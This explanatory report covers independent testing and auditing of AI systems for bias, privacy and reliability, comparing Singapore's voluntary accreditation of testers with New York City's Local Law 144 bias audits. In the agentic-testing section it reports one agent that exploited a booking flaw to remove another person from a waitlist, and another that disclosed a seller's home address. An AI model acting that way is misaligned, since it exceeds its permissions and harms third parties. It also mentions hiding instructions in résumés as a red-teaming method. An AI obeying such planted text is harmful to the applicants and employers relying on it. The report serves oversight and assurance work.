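# Third-party testing and independent auditing of AI systems for bias, privacy and reliability

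## What independent testing and auditing of AI systems involve

Third-party testing and independent auditing of AI systems are checks by people who neither built nor deployed the system. Testers run the system on chosen inputs and measure its outputs. Auditors judge the system, and often the organisation behind it, against a rule or standard. Accountants audit company accounts and laboratories test consumer goods in a similar way. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from CDT, a civil liberties nonprofit in Washington, reports that a growing number of American policymakers, companies and advocates want such checks for AI. Outsiders could have fewer conflicts of interest than a company reviewing itself, and could notice things that its own staff miss.

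Suppose a retail chain buys a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool is built around a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text to read and write language. It compares each résumé with the job description, scores it and lists the applicants for recruiters from highest score to lowest. The software company that built the tool is the developer, and the retailer is the deployer because it uses the tool on real people.

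The developer could test this tool before selling it, and the retailer could try it on last year's applications before signing the contract. An outside firm could examine it at either point. Once the tool is running, a regulator could ask for records, or a journalist could send in invented applications. Each would need something to check it against, such as discrimination law, data protection law, a published standard or the developer's own sales claims. Both the developer and the retailer have reason to care about the results. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that one developer, Workday, which sells human resources software, must answer claims that its product unlawfully weeded out people who had applied to other companies.

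### First, second and third parties

The international vocabulary for these checks, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), classifies them by the checker's relation to what is being checked. A first-party check is done by the developer, or by a consultant acting on its behalf and under its control. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a retailer deciding whether to buy it. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2024), published questions for such checks that organisations can put to suppliers of AI recruitment tools. A third-party check is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

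People who write about AI audits often define these parties differently, mainly according to whether the developer pays the auditor. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts an auditor under contract to the developer as a second party and reserves "third party" for organisations with no such contract. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the hired outsider an "external" auditor and includes regulators and journalists among third parties. ISO/IEC, by contrast, give regulators who protect consumers as an example of a second party. A firm that audits the hiring tool for a fee can therefore be a second or a third party, depending on the definition used.

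The simplest definition of a third party is anyone who neither built nor deployed the system. This leaves open who pays the auditor and who controls the findings. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) accept auditors paid by the organization they audit, provided there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. They work for an audit firm, BABL AI, so they have a stake in the question.

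### Tests, audits, certificates and the chain behind them

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) points out that people use "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably but expect different things from them. A test runs a system on chosen inputs and measures its outputs. For example, a tester might give a hiring tool the same résumé under two names and compare the scores. Red-teaming is testing in which the tester tries to make the system fail or misbehave, for instance by hiding an instruction to the AI inside a résumé.

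An audit is a structured examination that ends in a judgement against a stated criterion. It may use tests as evidence. When the test with two names shows a difference in scores, the auditor has to decide whether that difference is acceptable, and may also ask who at the company would have noticed it. Assurance is the general term for all activities that give other people justified confidence in a system.

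Certification is a third party's statement that a system or an organisation meets a standard. If a company makes this statement about its own product, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. Accreditation is a statement that a tester or certifier is competent and impartial. None of these statements is in itself a legal guarantee. Monitoring is repeated measurement while the system is in use. Certifiers also repeat their checks to keep a certificate valid, which ISO/IEC call surveillance.

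The retailer relies on the developer, which is the auditee and gives an auditor access to its tool and records. An accreditor vouches for the auditor. A regulator may set the criteria, decide who may audit, or act on a bad result. Accreditors had an international forum, the IAF, until it closed in January 2026. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) now directs readers to the Global Accreditation Cooperation.

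With independent auditing, people no longer have to trust the company but must trust its auditors, who then need auditing themselves. Lam and colleagues borrow the phrase "regress of mistrust" for this problem. Financial auditing deals with it partly through public overseers, such as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States. AI auditing has less oversight of this kind. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

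### The model and the application

A model is the trained AI component, and an application is the whole system around it, including data, software and prompts (the written instructions the model receives). The retailer bought an application, so a test of the LLM alone can miss faults that matter to applicants, or find faults that the application prevents.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) show in *Can AI Judge You?* that a model's assessment can depend heavily on how an application asks for it. They removed three required qualifications from a résumé for a software engineering job and gave the original and the weaker version to the same model. The model gave the weaker version a lower score when asked for a score, but shortlisted both every time when asked for a yes or no. A developer who chose the yes-or-no format would have a tool that overlooked the missing qualifications, even though the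 model could detect them.

Other faults lie entirely outside the model. Lam and colleagues imagine a hiring tool that splits its results over several screens, where candidates on the first screen are far more likely to hear from a recruiter. Two applicants with almost equal scores could then have very different chances of being contacted, and nobody would learn this from the scores alone.

In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed the literature on audits that look beyond the model. Even there, they found many documents that measured a model's accuracy and presented it as the system's performance. They locate the neglected faults in three places: between components, where a file converter might drop half of someone's work history before the model reads it; between a system and its surroundings, as when recruiters treat a score as a verdict;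 and between AI systems, where one might summarise résumés and another rank the summaries.

Model tests are still useful because everyone who builds on a model can use the same results. But the retailer wants to know how one configuration behaves on one set of jobs, and only a test of the application comes close to showing that.

### Bias, privacy and reliability

A system is biased if it treats groups of people differently without a relevant reason. Auditors of hiring tools often measure this with the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) shows how easily a test can miss bias. The researchers told several leading models not to discriminate and gave them résumés that differed only in the race and sex suggested by the names. The models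 showed little bias in a simple set-up. When the researchers added details that a real employer might supply (a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top tenth of candidates), the models favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Their written reasoning showed no sign of this bias. Removing names might not remove the bias, because the models also reacted to the college a candidate had attended.

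Testing for privacy means checking whether a system collects and uses personal information only as it should, and keeps it from people with no right to see it. McDonald's takes job applications through McHire, a chatbot platform built by Paradox.ai. In 2025 two security researchers logged in to it with "123456" as both username and password. According to *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today*, in Communications of the ACM, the login belonged to a forgotten test account. A second flaw let the researchers open other applicants' records, including home addresses, personality tests and conversations with the chatbot. Paradox.ai called this an isolated incident, though Krebs on Security (2025) reported further security breaches involving the company's employees in Vietnam. The language model played no part in the exposure, so a tester who checked only whether the model leaked its training data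 would have missed it.

A reliable system does its job correctly and consistently, even when an irrelevant detail changes. Roy and colleagues gave four models pairs of résumés and asked which candidate was stronger. All four chose the stronger candidate more often when that résumé came second. Two of them were wrong more often than right when the stronger résumé came first.

These properties are hard to separate in practice. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models for ranking applicants could react about as strongly to trivial edits as to changes that signalled race or gender. If changing an applicant's name changes the score, the tester therefore also has to measure how much trivial edits change it. Otherwise, the tester could mistake general instability for discrimination.

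### The stages of an engagement

No single procedure is generally accepted. Lam and colleagues set one out for compliance audits, and *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) tests another on a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a housing tool at a public agency. The two procedures have much in common, and the retailer's hiring tool can illustrate the steps.

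The parties first set the scope of the audit by agreeing on which version of the tool the auditor will examine, for which jobs, and whether to include recruiters' use of the scores. Kim and colleagues also have the assessor identify by name the people in each role, from the executives who wanted the tool to its users and the people it affects.

The next step is to set the criterion, a condition precise enough for an auditor to say whether the tool meets it. A minimum impact ratio is precise enough, as is a requirement that a named person be answerable for bias and have the power to change the product, but "The tool shall be fair" is not. Lam and colleagues included this kind of accountability in their criteria for Local Law 144, New York City's rule on bias audits of hiring tools. Bogen recommends setting the acceptable range before testing. Otherwise the auditee could see the result and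 then argue for a threshold that it passes.

An auditor's access determines what they can find out. It ranges from submitting résumés like any applicant to examining the developer's code, data and documents and interviewing its staff. Kim and colleagues reserve a separate grade for inadequate access, which is sensible because an auditor who could not examine the system properly should be able to say so instead of having to pass or fail it.

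An auditor can test the tool directly or verify tests that the developer has already run, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. Lam and colleagues prefer verification because it takes less effort at scale and because, they argue, auditors who do their own testing lack the distance to judge it. They concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. Verification can also miss a badly chosen test, since repeating the test faithfully gives the same wrong answer. Lam and colleagues' criteria partly address this by requiring the auditor to question the developer's choice of data and definition of success, such as whether "selected" means an interview or a job.

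The auditor then gives a pass or fail on each criterion, or a grade, and reports the findings. Lam and colleagues want the report to be public and to include the result on every criterion, after the auditee has had a chance to correct factual errors and material omissions. They say most audits fall short of this, often because the client's contract requires confidentiality.

Audit findings help applicants only if someone acts on them. When the ICO audited providers of AI recruitment tools, with their consent, its recommendations included collecting less personal information and explaining more clearly how they process it. The companies accepted or partly accepted every recommendation. A company that accepts a recommendation may still not carry it out, so Kim and colleagues have the assessor return to check what the organisation has changed and ask what prevented the remaining changes. The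 retest has to cover the whole new version of the tool, because fixing one part can cause a fault in another.

### Four positions

There is more agreement about these steps than about who should initiate them. Some people favour voluntary testing by accredited firms, the approach behind Singapore's accreditation programme, because they expect companies to open their systems to competent testers if they get something useful in return. Others argue that the law must require audits, as New York City does for hiring tools, because the companies with the most to hide will not volunteer.

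In a third position, the organisation does the main work itself, since its staff know the system best, and outsiders certify that its procedures are sound. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, describes a related role for outside assessors, who can test the developer's safety conclusions with a different method or provide expertise its staff lack. The fourth position relies on researchers, journalists and civil society groups whom no company has commissioned. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, reports on a workshop where experts asked for legal protection for people who do this work.

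These positions differ first on what a test can prove. CDT says it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. A certificate or legal duty is worth little if the test behind it is poor. The positions also differ on whether an auditor can be independent when paid by the organization it audits, who should pay for the work, and how long a result stays valid once the developer has changed the model or the retailer has started using the tool for other jobs.

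## The case for voluntary testing by accredited firms: Singapore

Singapore relies mainly on voluntary testing to build trust in AI. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that regulates and promotes the country's digital industries, leads this work with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. The foundation develops testing tools and accredits testing firms.

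The case for voluntary testing starts from the premise that companies and the public will make full use of AI only if they trust it. In October 2026 IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, named the first accredited testers and said the aim was to "help organisations adopt AI with greater confidence", according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026).

Trust in AI systems depends on evidence from competent testers. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), from the government's Economic Development Board, reports the Foundation's view that businesses struggle to identify qualified AI testing firms because nobody has clearly defined what makes a firm qualified, and that firms with the necessary skills are scarce. Accreditation is meant to help with both problems. Roy Choudhury (2026), in *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing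 firms*, reports that the minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, wanted it to uphold confidence in the testers. This partly answers the "regress of mistrust", the problem that auditors need checking too.

The last part of the argument is that a testing market should come before a legal duty to test. A law requiring every employer to test its hiring tool would achieve little if only a few firms could do the work and each did it differently. IMDA and the Foundation do not argue for this order outright, but their programmes follow it. Their presentation *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) lists "a viable AI assurance market" among their aims, along with material for eventual testing standards. They also invite regulators to watch the tests and use what they learn in their own requirements.

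### AI Verify and Moonshot

IMDA introduced AI Verify in 2022 as a toolkit for companies to examine their own systems. It combines software for technical tests with a checklist of good practice that follows eleven principles: transparency, explainability, repeatability, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth with social and environmental well-being.

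Each principle leads to outcomes that a company can document. One calls for regular tests for safety and possible harms, and another for tests for potential bias. A developer that completes the checklist for its hiring tool can therefore show that it looked for bias, but a reader would need the test results to know whether it found any. The technical software could test older kinds of models, which classify things or predict numbers, but not large language models.

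Project Moonshot, the Foundation's open-source toolkit, fills that gap. It runs red-teaming exercises and benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a method of scoring. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) compares a benchmark to a school exam. The dataset is the question paper, the metric is the grading scale and the evaluator is the teacher who marks the answers.

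The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how to test an application with Moonshot. The user connects the application, enters an access key and chooses a package of tests, called a cookbook. The data disclosure package also requires an LLM judge, a language model that scores the application's answers. The Foundation's example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Two testers could put the same questions to the same application and report different failure rates because they used different evaluators to judge the answers. IMDA says Moonshot uses a model called LlamaGuard for one benchmark of harmful content because it missed fewer unacceptable answers than the alternatives considered. IMDA also warns that an LLM judge may share the weaknesses it is supposed to detect, give different scores on different runs, or favour long answers, so it advises having human experts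 check a sample.

### The Starter Kit for language-model applications

IMDA's Starter Kit, published in January 2026, is a set of voluntary guidelines for testing an application before release. IMDA drew on the Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025, in which outside firms tested working applications, and on comments from more than 60 companies. The kit covers five risks: false or invented answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and vulnerability to prompts that try to override an application's safeguards. An earlier version covered all of these except biased decisions.

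The procedure has three steps. The developer first identifies the relevant risks, decides how much to test and sets a threshold for each result. It then runs the tests. Finally, it compares the results with the thresholds and decides what to fix.

IMDA does not set the thresholds itself. It argues that no baseline could suit every application, since a tool for medical diagnosis needs to be more accurate than one that answers general customer enquiries. This is reasonable, but it means that two developers can both report that their hiring tools passed even if one set a much easier threshold. A retailer comparing the tools would need to see the thresholds as well as the results.

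IMDA recommends testing the application's outputs first and then its components. Output tests treat the application as a black box. To look for bias, a tester can compare results across groups, which IMDA calls parity testing, or change one attribute, such as an applicant's name, which it calls perturbation testing. In a component test, the tester examines one part alone or switches it off to see what changes. With the hiring tool, a tester might turn off a filter that removes names and compare the scores. Component tests can also expose a fault behind a correct answer. IMDA's example is an application that answers a question correctly even though its search component retrieved irrelevant documents.

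IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Tests of this size can find common faults but easily miss rare ones. If a fault affects a proportion p of prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent prompts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a test of 200 prompts would miss a fault that affects one prompt in a hundred about 13% of the time.

Detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts by the formula above, not the roughly 10,000 that IMDA states in the kit. Testing with 10,000 prompts would give only a 63% chance of seeing such a failure. The higher number strengthens the case for IMDA's advice to add red-teaming or large-scale simulation where rare failures could do serious harm.

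IMDA also recommends public benchmarks for some of the five risks, so that developers can compare their applications with others. It recommends none for bias in decisions or for data leakage, because it argues that the definition of fairness depends on the use and that each application has access to different sensitive data. A tester checking a hiring tool for bias or leaks of applicants' details therefore has to design much of the test from scratch. Common tests are easiest to build for general facts and harmful content, which matter less to a job applicant than bias and privacy do.

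### Testing what an agent does

On 14 October 2026 IMDA released a second guide, the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability. An AI agent can use software tools and carry out tasks with little supervision, so it can do harm before anyone reads its answer. According to AsiaOne, the kit's four steps are identifying risks, designing tests, analysing results and logs, and continuous monitoring and retesting. The January kit covers monitoring at the end of its last step rather than as a separate step.

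The main change is that testers examine an agent's actions as well as its final output. Ng gave the example of an agent asked to book a gym class in Australia. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A tester who checked only for the outcome the user wanted could have counted this as a success, because the problem would have been visible only in the record of the agent's actions.

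According to Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, testers use that record to check which tools the agent used, what information it opened and what it decided. They also check whether it made mistakes, took unauthorised actions or kept to its permissions, and whether the safeguards worked. These checks matter for privacy too. In another of Ng's examples, Meta's Muse agent gave a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge.

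This kind of testing needs more cooperation from the developer than a black-box test. An outsider who can only send requests to an agent may never learn which files it opened, so the developer has to keep complete logs and share them, which it can refuse to do in a voluntary system.

IMDA consulted Singapore's AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies on the guide, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Consulting companies that sell agents probably made the guide more practical, but those companies also have an interest in keeping its demands modest.

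### The Sandbox

The Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which IMDA and the Foundation opened on 7 July 2025, introduces companies that have built or deployed a generative AI application to firms that can test it. The Sandbox is closer to a matching service that also offers guidance than to a protected software environment. The testing firm does the work on its own systems or its client's. OECD.AI's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) gives a maximum of three months for each engagement.

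The application must be in use or intended for use, and the test must add to what IMDA and the Foundation already know, for example by covering a new industry or type of risk. The Sandbox does not cover the foundation models on which applications run, because IMDA believes that applications affect the public most directly. It therefore misses faults that every application built on the same model might share, unless they appear in the one being tested.

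IMDA and AI Verify Foundation do not charge for guidance or introductions to testing firms. The testing firm may charge its client, and in 2025 the two organisations were working towards subsidising those fees. Some firms had tested for free in the hope of winning later business, which gave them a reason not to upset their clients.

By May 2026, the Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). That total seems to include the pilot's 17 deployers, since the Foundation counted 13 pairs in the latest group and Roy Choudhury counts the 30 applications from February 2025, when the pilot began. If so, the Sandbox itself added 13 tests in its first ten months.

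Companies do sometimes volunteer systems that could harm people. The latest group included two recruitment systems. The testing firm Asenion examined an AI agent that impress.ai built for hiring, and another firm, AIDX, tested how the job site Jobstreet uses a language model to match people with jobs. Other firms tested a hospital's chatbot for junior doctors and a chatbot that gives children emotional support.

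### Accrediting the testers

The Foundation uses the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) to tell buyers which testing firms it considers competent. Teo announced the programme on 18 May 2026, and Ng named the first five firms on 14 October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

The Foundation publishes its accreditation criteria in the *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. The Foundation compares the testing services that a firm claims to offer with guidelines such as the Starter Kit. It also checks that the firm has a relevant track record, sound finances, and enough staff and capacity, and that it can do what it advertises. The firm must commit to doing business in Singapore. Companies that sell only testing software do not qualify, because the programme is for firms that offer testing as a service.

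Firms pay nothing to apply or to become accredited, because the Foundation wants to keep the barrier low for capable firms. It may also introduce accredited firms to potential customers. Accreditation lasts twelve months. At renewal, the Foundation can check that a firm has kept up with new methods and hold it to any changes in the Foundation's standards.

Ng stressed that the Foundation recognises each firm for specific competencies, and that accreditation does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system. A firm that is good at testing whether chatbots invent facts may know little about employment discrimination, so a retailer needs to ask what a firm's accreditation covers.

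The Foundation is unusually direct about the limits of the programme:

- Accreditation does not guarantee or certify that an AI system is completely safe or free of risk.
- A test covers a defined set of risks. It leaves out emergent risks, differences between deployments and risks that come from connecting the system to other companies' software.
- The result applies to the system at the time of the test, and later changes and updates fall outside it.
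- The organisation that buys the test remains responsible for accepting the risks that are left and for adding any safeguards it needs.

These exclusions could matter a great deal to the retailer. Suppose an accredited firm tests the hiring tool in March on a sample of office jobs. In May the retailer connects the tool to its own applicant database and starts using it for warehouse jobs, and in July the developer replaces the underlying language model. The March result covers none of these changes, but the developer could still truthfully advertise that an accredited firm had tested its product.

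### A standard that foreign buyers could accept

A Singaporean list of testers has limited value abroad unless foreign buyers understand what the testers did. Singapore has therefore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. In *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, the government's trade and business agency, say the standard will make benchmarking and red-teaming results easier to reproduce and compare.

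Comparable results could make trade cheaper. If the developer of the hiring tool sells it in Singapore, Malaysia and Germany, and buyers in each country want a different test, the developer has to pay for three tests whose results can't be compared. With a shared method, a German buyer could read a Singaporean tester's report and decide whether the score was good enough, without the countries having to agree on a pass mark. IMDA and Enterprise Singapore also point to Singapore's leading role on AI in a working group on digital trade standards in ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries.

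The proposal is narrower and less advanced than its publicity suggests. In mid-2026 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) still listed it as under development, with a first draft from a working group. It is due to become a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects too unsettled for a full international standard. It covers systems that take a written prompt and return text, so it would probably cover the hiring tool. It would not cover a voice interviewer, and it would miss much of what matters about an agent that acts in other software.

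A shared method also cannot make every result comparable. Red-teaming depends partly on the testers' skill, so one team may find a weakness that another misses under the same rules. Two testers checking for bias could follow the same procedure and still choose different groups, jobs and definitions of fairness.

### What the central bank asks of banks

Singapore comes closest to requiring tests in the financial sector. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk that cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the four main expectations. Institutions should oversee AI risks with clear lines of accountability, manage those risks throughout a system's life, manage the risks of third-party AI, and do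 this in proportion to the risk.

The MAS guidelines' requirements for oversight and risk-management systems take effect in October 2027, and those for controls over a system's life cycle follow in October 2028 (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*; Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). MAS guidelines do not have the force of law, but MAS can consider a failure to follow them when it judges how risky an institution is.

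None of the four expectations requires a bank to hire an outside tester, let alone an accredited one, but they put indirect pressure on banks to do so. Financial institutions will be accountable for the AI in their services even when another company developed, operates or provides it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A bank that buys a hiring tool or a customer chatbot can no longer leave the risk with the supplier, so it has a good reason to ask for evidence. It could get that evidence from an accredited firm, its own staff or the supplier. Singapore's approach works best if many banks choose the accredited firm, and the expectations will not all apply until 2028.

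### Objections and replies

The most obvious weakness is that the accreditor has an interest in the industry's success. IMDA and Enterprise Singapore describe IMDA's job as developing "a vibrant digital economy", and the AI Verify Foundation belongs to IMDA. The Foundation sets the standard testing firms must meet, introduces them to customers and wants their market to grow. Removing a well-known firm from the list would also damage the Foundation's own programme.

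The Foundation knew most of the firms before it accredited them. AIDX, Knovel, Resaro and Vulcan all tested applications in the latest Sandbox group. IMDA had also worked with Resaro and Singapore Airlines to test the airline's search assistant, as Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes. Prior contact is hard to avoid in such a small field. It gave the Foundation a chance to see the firms' work, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the Foundation judged them strictly.

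The Foundation replies that accreditation is an independent process that assesses firms against a "meaningful and practical bar", with attention to clear documentation. The Foundation charges no fees, which helps because it does not depend on income from the firms it assesses. But its published criteria cover competence and business strength and do not mention conflicts of interest. Under the international definition, accreditation should confirm that a tester is impartial as well as competent. Asenion's Fion Lee-Madan said in May 2026 that accreditation lets testing companies prove "there is independence", but the published criteria do not support that claim. The condition about doing business in Singapore makes sense as industrial policy but is irrelevant to how well a firm tests.

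Voluntary demand is a separate problem, because the developers with the most to hide have the least reason to volunteer. The Foundation tries to change the incentives by introducing companies to testers for free and letting them advertise their efforts. Ng expects demand for independent assessments to grow, and the MAS guidelines may well help in finance, but they do not help people who apply to a retailer. There were thirty applications in about fifteen months, with the state finding the testers, which does not show that many companies would arrange and pay for tests themselves.

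Singapore has not ruled out going beyond voluntary testing. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament in November 2026 that the government was developing safeguards and standards for AI agents with industry, regulators and international partners. Lau presented these as support for wider adoption. The best argument for building the kits and the pool of accredited firms first is that they would make mandatory testing easier to apply if the government decided to require it.

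The hardest objection to answer is that the public may never see the results. In the Sandbox, only the testing firm and its client receive them, unless one of the two asks to share them with IMDA. A company can also keep other regulators out of the process. A developer whose hiring tool did badly could fix it, but could also keep selling it unchanged without disclosing the results.

IMDA and AI Verify Foundation expect participants to publish a case study covering the system's design, the risks, the tests, how the tester defined good and bad results, the difficulties and the effort involved. Other testers can learn from this, and companies might not bring their systems if they had to publish every failure. The compromise is sensible for a programme that aims to improve testing. However, a job applicant can learn from a case study how someone tested a hiring tool, but not whether the tool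 treated people fairly.

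## The case for audits required by law, and New York City's record

The case for compulsory audits starts from the main weakness of Singapore's approach, which is that the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) draws on economists who argue that firms report on themselves only when they lose less by reporting than by keeping quiet. If that holds for AI, voluntarily published results will make the tools look better than they are.

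The people a tool affects usually can't test it for bias themselves. A rejected job applicant sees one decision, which could have many causes. Checking whether the tool favours men requires the outcomes and sex of hundreds of applicants, and usually only the employer or the developer holds those records. A bank buying a chatbot can demand evidence from the supplier before it signs the contract, but an applicant has no such bargaining power and often doesn't know which tool an employer uses, or whether it uses one at all.

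Supporters of compulsory audits therefore want the law to require publication as well as the audit. If every employer had to publish the same figures, a job seeker could compare two retailers, a researcher could study a whole industry and a regulator could see where to investigate. The duty would also create steady work for auditors, as similar duties have done in accounting. Singapore is building up the supply of testers first, whereas these supporters expect the supply to grow once the law creates demand.

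### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to Wright and colleagues. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021 by 38 votes to 4 (Fortune, 2021). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) writes the detailed rules and enforces them. It published two drafts and held two public hearings before adopting the final rule, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023 (DCWP, 2023).

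New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation. The output must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in screening people for a job or a promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), from a law firm, explains that the department's rule narrows this phrase to three situations:

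- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion that it reached in another way, such as a recruiter's judgement.

The retailer's ranking tool meets this test if recruiters interview the twenty applicants with the highest scores without considering anything else. It probably doesn't if they give the score the same weight as work experience and never let it overrule their own judgment.

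DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), which answers common questions about the law, describes other limits. The law covers a job only if it is linked to an office in the city or if an employment agency based there uses the tool. It also protects people only once they have applied for a specific job. An employer therefore needs no audit to use AI to search a résumé database and invite some people to apply, although that step could exclude a whole group.

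An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. At a minimum, the auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law doesn't require the auditor to check for bias by age or disability, or to check whether the tool picks good candidates or keeps applicants' data safe. Alexandra Givens, the president of CDT, criticised the omission of age and disability before the law took effect. Fortune also reported her warning that audits could give developers a "fig leaf" for risky products.

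*Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, by the research institute Data & Society, describes the law as making employers account for how their systems treat the actual population of job seekers. The department's guidance is looser. The auditor should normally use records of real applicants, but an employer using a tool for the first time can rely on other employers' records, even if those employers were filling different kinds of job. A retailer could therefore start using a tool to rank warehouse applicants after an audit based on other companies' records of office applicants. If there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data, and the department requires only an explanation of where the data came from.

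The auditor must not work for the employer or the developer, have a significant financial interest in either, or have helped to build, distribute or use the tool. The department doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. A developer may have its own tool audited and offer the results to its customers, but the employer remains responsible for making sure a valid audit exists.

The employer must then publish a summary, or a link to one, in the jobs section of its website. The summary must give the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants, and the selection or scoring rate and impact ratio for each group. It must also state how many applicants the auditor could not place in a group, and when the employer began using the tool. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

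Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool selected women half as often as men would have to publish that figure, but the law would not require it to change the tool or stop using it. Other laws against discrimination would still apply. If an audit means judging a system against a stated criterion, New York's "bias audit" is closer to a test whose results must be published.

Employers must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Applicants can ask in writing what data the tool collects, where the data comes from and how long the employer keeps it. They can also request a different selection process, but Wright and colleagues point out that the employer can refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it to agree. One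 general notice on the employer's website is enough, so many applicants could complete the process without seeing it.

The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses a tool in breach of the law counts as a new violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, although missing notices could add to this because they count as separate violations. Applicants cannot sue an employer under Local Law 144 for failing to get an audit, but they keep any existing right to sue for discrimination.

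### The employer decides whether the law applies

Whether a tool falls under the law depends partly on how recruiters use it, which outsiders cannot see. Two retailers could buy the same tool, and only one would need an audit because it gave the tool's scores more weight than any other factor. Each would decide for itself whether the law applied, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision. Wright and colleagues found an employer that published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law didn't cover its tool.

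Employers can also legally avoid falling under the law while still using the tool. The retailer could tell its recruiters to give the score the same weight as several other factors. This might be an improvement if recruiters then looked properly at applicants with low scores. But busy recruiters might keep starting at the top of the list, in which case only the written policy would change.

Developers have no duties under the law, although they know most about the tools. Wright and colleagues explain that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not developers based elsewhere. Employers are accountable for the tools they use, but most lease them, and neither they nor their auditors can usually see the underlying software or training data.

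### What students found on employers' websites

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the documents that the law requires. The students searched like job seekers, spending up to half an hour on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, but did not submit applications. The researchers checked the students' findings, and Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, wrote to the employers to ask whether the study had missed anything.

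Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers, only 11 of which had published both. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit report and 12 had published a notice.

The researchers are careful not to call these numbers mass disobedience, though they look like it. An employer with no audit report on its website might not use a covered tool, or might have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't apply. It might never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it prefers to keep private. It might also have posted the report somewhere the students didn't look, or emailed applicants the notice that seemed to be missing. Only some of these explanations would amount to a breach, and nobody outside the employer can tell which one applies.

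Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nobody knows how many employers should have published an audit. If only 14 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used covered tools, all of them had published an audit, but if half of the 267 used them, only about one in ten had. The students' findings fit both cases equally well.

The employers' replies suggest that the law's definition is part of the explanation. Of the 26 that answered Consumer Reports, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. Another company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also reports that some employers gave up the tools altogether, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. The law did change what these employers did, but that didn't necessarily reduce bias,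 since nobody has to audit the recruiters who take over from the tools.

The study mostly sampled employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may offer little evidence about shops, warehouses and restaurants. The search also took place early, when employers and auditors were still working out what the law meant.

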